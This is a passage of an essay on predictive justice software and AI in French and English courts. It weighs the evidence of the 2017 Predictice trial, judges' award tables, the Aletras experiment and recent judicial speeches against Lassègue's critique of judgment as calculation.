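The EU wrote those duties for tools that judges use, but French judges have used very few so far. Two appeal courts tried predictive software in 2017, and the judges researchers interviewed soon lost interest in it. The rest of the evidence is mainly computer experiments on old judgments and studies of what lawyers, judges and vendors want. The evidence bears on Lassègue's claims about how judges behave when they see a forecast, but hardly at all on his history of writing.

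### The trial of 2017

Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), in *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, studied the trial of the product at one of the two courts, which lasted about three months and covered only civil cases. They interviewed the vendor's project leader twice and four of the judges, about half of those who took part and probably the more enthusiastic half. Four volunteers are not a representative sample of French judges, but if even they had no use for the product, their colleagues are unlikely to have liked it more.

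The project leader had expected something like the workshops the firm ran for companies, where staff enjoyed the break and exchanged views. One judge said in greeting that the nightmare had arrived, and the rest sat down and worked alone, as judges do. The courts' computers were so old that many judges saw only a degraded version of the software. All four interviewees tried it a few times and gave up, because it returned too many irrelevant judgments and they could not search properly by their own criteria.

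The study names neither the courts nor the firm, but the trial matches the one that the Rennes and Douai appeal courts ran that year with Predictice's software. In October 2017 the justice ministry and the Rennes court announced that the version tested added nothing useful to the research tools judges already had. The court's president also complained of absurd results, which arose because the program did not distinguish words that merely appeared in a judgment from the reasons for it. Such a program might link medical certificates to high awards, even though some judges had mentioned a certificate only to reject it.

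That is a very clear example of what Lassègue criticizes, handling signs without their meaning, but it mostly shows that this was a poor search tool.

### The spreadsheet judges already had

Licoppe and Dumoulin's findings in the judges' offices are a bigger problem for Lassègue's critique than the software's failure. For repetitive cases, judges filled in templates that one of them had written and shared. For bodily injury, they had a reference table of awards, which a working group of judges drew up and the national school for judges now teaches. For unfair dismissal, as in the warehouse worker's case, the employment chamber had an Excel file that calculated the award from the employee's age and length of service. One judge pointed out that they had not waited for a software company before trying to make their decisions consistent.

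Licoppe and Dumoulin cite *Justice digitale* in a footnote as an example of writing on predictive justice that is normative and often remote from actual use. The criticism seems fair. The software looks like a break with past practice when compared with a judge working alone with law books, but the judges in the study saw it as a bigger and clumsier version of their own tables.

The judges' quarrels over those tables also began before the software, without digital writing to provoke them. Some judges resented a ministry instruction that would only have standardised vocabulary, such as the word for a car. Around 2008 to 2010, some court presidents opposed giving lawyers the bodily injury table because they feared that it would constrain judges and that lawyers would reproach judges for departing from it. Several interviewees worried about the "lazy judge" who simply copies the figure.

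Lassègue has a good answer on control, but it is an argument about who owns the tool. Judges wrote the spreadsheet, could correct it and could argue about who should see it. A company owns the predictive software and sells it to lawyers and insurers whether judges like it or not, as Licoppe and Dumoulin themselves stress.

The trial also produced the closest thing to evidence for Garapon's herd effect. When given the software, several judges first looked up their own decisions to see whether they were near the average. One looked up a colleague, nudged her and told her that she was below it, as predicted. These judges compared themselves with the average, but nobody followed their later awards to see whether they moved towards it. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same files to two groups of judges and show the figures to only one group.

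The interviewees suggested that the pressure would be greatest on first-instance judges who handle a bit of everything, because they have fewer grounds for disregarding an average than an appeal judge who specialises in one kind of dispute. If that is right, the herd effect depends on workload and experience as much as on the software, and a court could reduce it by giving judges more time.

All four judges expected lawyers to settle more of the standard cases once they had the figures. One thought accident victims would gain, because insurers' first offers tended to be lower than court awards. Courts would then keep the unusual cases, in which judges have the most freedom. Licoppe and Dumoulin are wary, because reformers made the same promise about fast-track criminal procedures, which put more pressure on judges and prosecutors to get through cases.

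### Eight out of ten at Strasbourg

Much of the excitement about predicting judgments goes back to a 2016 experiment by the computer scientist Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues. They took 584 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on torture, fair trial and private life, with as many violations as non-violations, and removed the part that announces the result. A program learned from most of the judgments which words and phrases went with a violation, then classified the rest. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Licoppe and Dumoulin note that writers in French and English often cite the study, and that such projections can be a hindrance when they replace attention to what courts do.

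This is a weak test of prediction, because the court wrote those texts after it had decided. If a judge found the warehouse worker's dismissal unfair, the judgment will probably describe her child's hospital appointments at length, while a judge who found against her might give them half a line. A program that reads the finished account can use that difference to "predict" the result. A real forecast would have to start from what the parties filed before the hearing, when nobody had yet decided which facts mattered.

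The experiment gives little support to the view that judging is computation, because the judges had already done the selecting. It also does not count for or against Lassègue, whose objection never depended on how accurate the forecasts are.

### A vendor who rejects prediction

Jacques Lévy-Véhel, a mathematician, is one of the bluntest critics of predictive justice, although he is president of Case Law Analytics, which sells something close to it. He wrote the technical part of *Comment le numérique transforme le droit et la justice* (Godefroy, Lebaron and Lévy-Vehel, 2019), a report for a public research body. He calls the idea of predicting justice empty because two judges may decide the same file differently, and one judge may decide similar files differently depending on the length of the hearing or the preceding case. He also calls it dangerous because, he argues, a computer that could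 predict a decision would in practice prescribe it.

That last step is the complaint Garapon and Lassègue make about moving from describing to prescribing, and Lévy-Véhel, a software maker, concedes it. But he has a commercial interest in doing so. He goes on to distinguish his method from the plain statistics that other firms sell.

Legal experts choose the criteria for each narrow type of dispute, such as payments between spouses after a divorce. The company then trains models on past judgments until its 100 virtual judges reproduce the range of decisions a given court would make. According to the report, the virtual judges' results should match the Paris appeal court's decisions on 100 cases that meet the same criteria.

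The match is weaker evidence of how far judges differ than it sounds. No court decides one file 100 times, so the model has to learn from different files that look alike on the listed criteria. For example, every judge might award €10,000 to a worker who was late for no good reason and €16,000 to one with a sick child. If the criteria leave children out and half the workers have a sick child, the screen will show 50 virtual judges at each figure, and the user will see a divided court even though the judges agree completely. Lévy-Véhel admits that the remaining uncertainty mixes the variability of judges with everything the criteria miss. But the phrase "virtual judges" may lead users to attribute all of it to the judges. Lassègue thinks the purpose of a trial is to deal with exactly what the criteria miss.

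Lêmy Godefroy, who wrote the legal part, would limit these tools to legally similar disputes and exclude cases with unclear rules or novel facts. She also recommends showing judges a distribution instead of an average, which they could copy without interpreting it. This is a sensible remedy for the herd effect, but if the distribution has a tall peak in the middle, a tired judge may be just as tempted to copy that. Godefroy and colleagues also propose that a public authority certify the tools of makers who request it.

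### Who wants the forecast

The survey of the professions that Marcel Moritz led deals with their interests. Léonard and Moritz found no profession united for or against the software. One side consisted of innovation-minded entrepreneurs, business lawyers and some elite schools. The other was a looser alliance of traditional lawyers, more scientifically minded designers, and parts of the judiciary and the universities. Judges at the Court of Cassation, whose job is to keep the law uniform, liked the idea of harmonising decisions more than trial judges did. Lawyers thought statistics on individual judges could be useful but were much less keen on public statistics about individual lawyers.

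Mapping opinion this way cannot show how the software affects judgments, but it does support reading the rivalry between law and digital legality as one between public institutions and firms. The traditional bar mainly demanded that parties be able to challenge the algorithm, if necessary by seeing its source code, and the vendors invoked trade secrecy in response. That agrees with Garapon and Lassègue's best practical point, that a calculation is hard to contest in court.

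The vendors' most serious reply concerns fairness. Larret-Chahine, who co-founded Predictice and has an obvious interest in selling its software, argued that it would make courts more transparent and their decisions more alike. If one court awards twice as much as another for the same injury, litigants can't see this without figures, however good each hearing is. Lassègue has no very good answer to this inequality between courts, because his defence of the trial concerns what happens within a single hearing.

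Still, as Léonard and Moritz observe, those who praise harmonisation never fully explain how the tools would bring it about. If judges move towards the average because they see it, the vendors are relying on the herd effect that Garapon fears. A company that wants transparent courts but keeps its own method secret is also asking for more transparency than it offers.

The state also tried to build its own tool. A decree of March 2020 authorised the justice ministry to develop DataJust, an algorithm meant to extract awards for bodily injury from appeal judgments and produce a reference table for parties and judges. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected legal challenges to it at the end of 2021. The ministry dropped it a few weeks later because getting data clean enough for reliable results would have taken more work and money than it was prepared to spend. The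 objection about private ownership would not have applied to DataJust, but the project's end for these practical reasons is not evidence for or against the idea that a judgment can be a calculation.

### Chatbots at the courthouse door

All these tools produced numbers. Language models also produce text, and they have reached the courts largely through litigants. In France, official plans have focused on helping staff. In April 2025, a Court of Cassation working group set out possible uses, such as searching and sorting files, and in June a report to the justice minister recommended a secure AI assistant.

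English judges have spoken more openly about how AI is affecting their work. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture given in Sydney on 18 August 2026, Vos (2026) said that practically every litigant now takes their problem to a chatbot before seeing a lawyer. Geoffrey Vos spoke as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. His colleagues find that many AI-written arguments from people without lawyers are better than what such people used to file. There are also more cases, which he counts as better access to justice. His successor, Colin Birss, seems more concerned about the number of cases. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reports that he suggested a strict page limit to help judges who are struggling with AI-drafted claims.

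This development is hard to fit into Lassègue's account of loss. Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* reports a speech to housing lawyers in which Vos said that tenants facing eviction often can't state their complaints coherently, and that AI can turn those complaints into whatever legal defence they contain. Tenants who would have stayed silent now have something to put to the judge, so the technology that Lassègue and Longo criticise is at least partly meeting the demand for emancipation that they said deserved a hearing.

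### Vos's proposal

Vos expects AI to do more than help with drafting. In April 2026 he told Scottish judges that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges", according to *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"* in Local Government Lawyer. In Sydney he said he expected people to accept machine decisions in small disputes at first instance, mainly because they are cheap. He thought machines might start by deciding amounts, such as damages for personal injury or the value of a minority shareholding. His examples were eBay, which by his account settles 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent without human intervention, and an American arbitration body whose AI drafts awards in small construction disputes for a human arbitrator to review. Those construction cases are decided on documents alone, so the parties had already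 given up the courtroom whose loss Garapon and Lassègue regret.

Vos's condition is that both parties freely give informed consent. He thinks an AI can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, and that only new legislation could take away the right to a human judge. The judiciary's official position is stricter for now. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that a statement issued by Birss allows AI to support court work but not to replace judges' decisions.

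Part of Lassègue's objection no longer applies if both litigants agree to let a machine decide. They may already settle, go to arbitration or toss a coin, so it would be odd to forbid them a machine. But he and Longo also hold that a community must keep applying its rules to keep them its own, and two litigants cannot waive that for everyone else. Delay can also pressure people into consenting. If the warehouse worker can choose between a free machine decision this afternoon and a hearing in eighteen months, she will probably choose the machine. The longer the queue, the more people will do the same, so a government could obtain nearly universal consent by neglecting the courts.

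A second difficulty is telling a machine that decides from one that assists, and Vos is franker about it than most enthusiasts. He says a judge who receives 1,000 recommended decisions will end up approving them because time and money run out. Reading them at five minutes each would take over 80 hours, and five minutes isn't long enough to find out what is wrong with a case.

### When the machine gives reasons

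Garapon and Lassègue's complaint that a calculation is hard to contest was strong against tools that gave only a figure, such as 62 per cent, but it is weaker against a language model that can give reasons. The model can write that a worker was late 31 times, that her child's treatment explains 28 of those times, and that dismissal was therefore excessive. Her employer can contest each of these steps. Frydman, a legal philosopher in Brussels, lists the duty to give reasons among the foundations of the rule of law that AI puts under strain, but with a language model the problem is no longer a lack of reasons.

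The remaining doubt is whether the result depends on those reasons. This is easier to check with a machine than with a judge, because nobody can make a judge forget evidence. A sceptic can delete the hospital letters from the file and run the machine again. If the worker still wins, the result did not depend on the reasons in the paragraph about her child.

So the argument that calculation leaves out reasons has lost much of its force, and Lassègue would do better not to rely on it. That leaves his argument about who may set a rule aside and answer for it. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, reports the legal futurist Richard Susskind's view that the need for human judgement won't protect lawyers from AI. That may well be right about lawyers, whose clients mostly want a result, but a judge also exercises public power over people who may not have wanted it. Briggs (2026) raised the same question as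 Lassègue in a speech for the UK Supreme Court, urging people to identify what the human elements of the process contribute to the rule of law before it is too late to preserve them.

Language models make one of Lassègue's worries more pressing than it was in 2018. They can produce a fluent draft judgment, including the reasons, that the judge need only sign, whereas a judge who saw a figure of 62 per cent still had to write the judgment and might discover while writing that the figure didn't fit the case.
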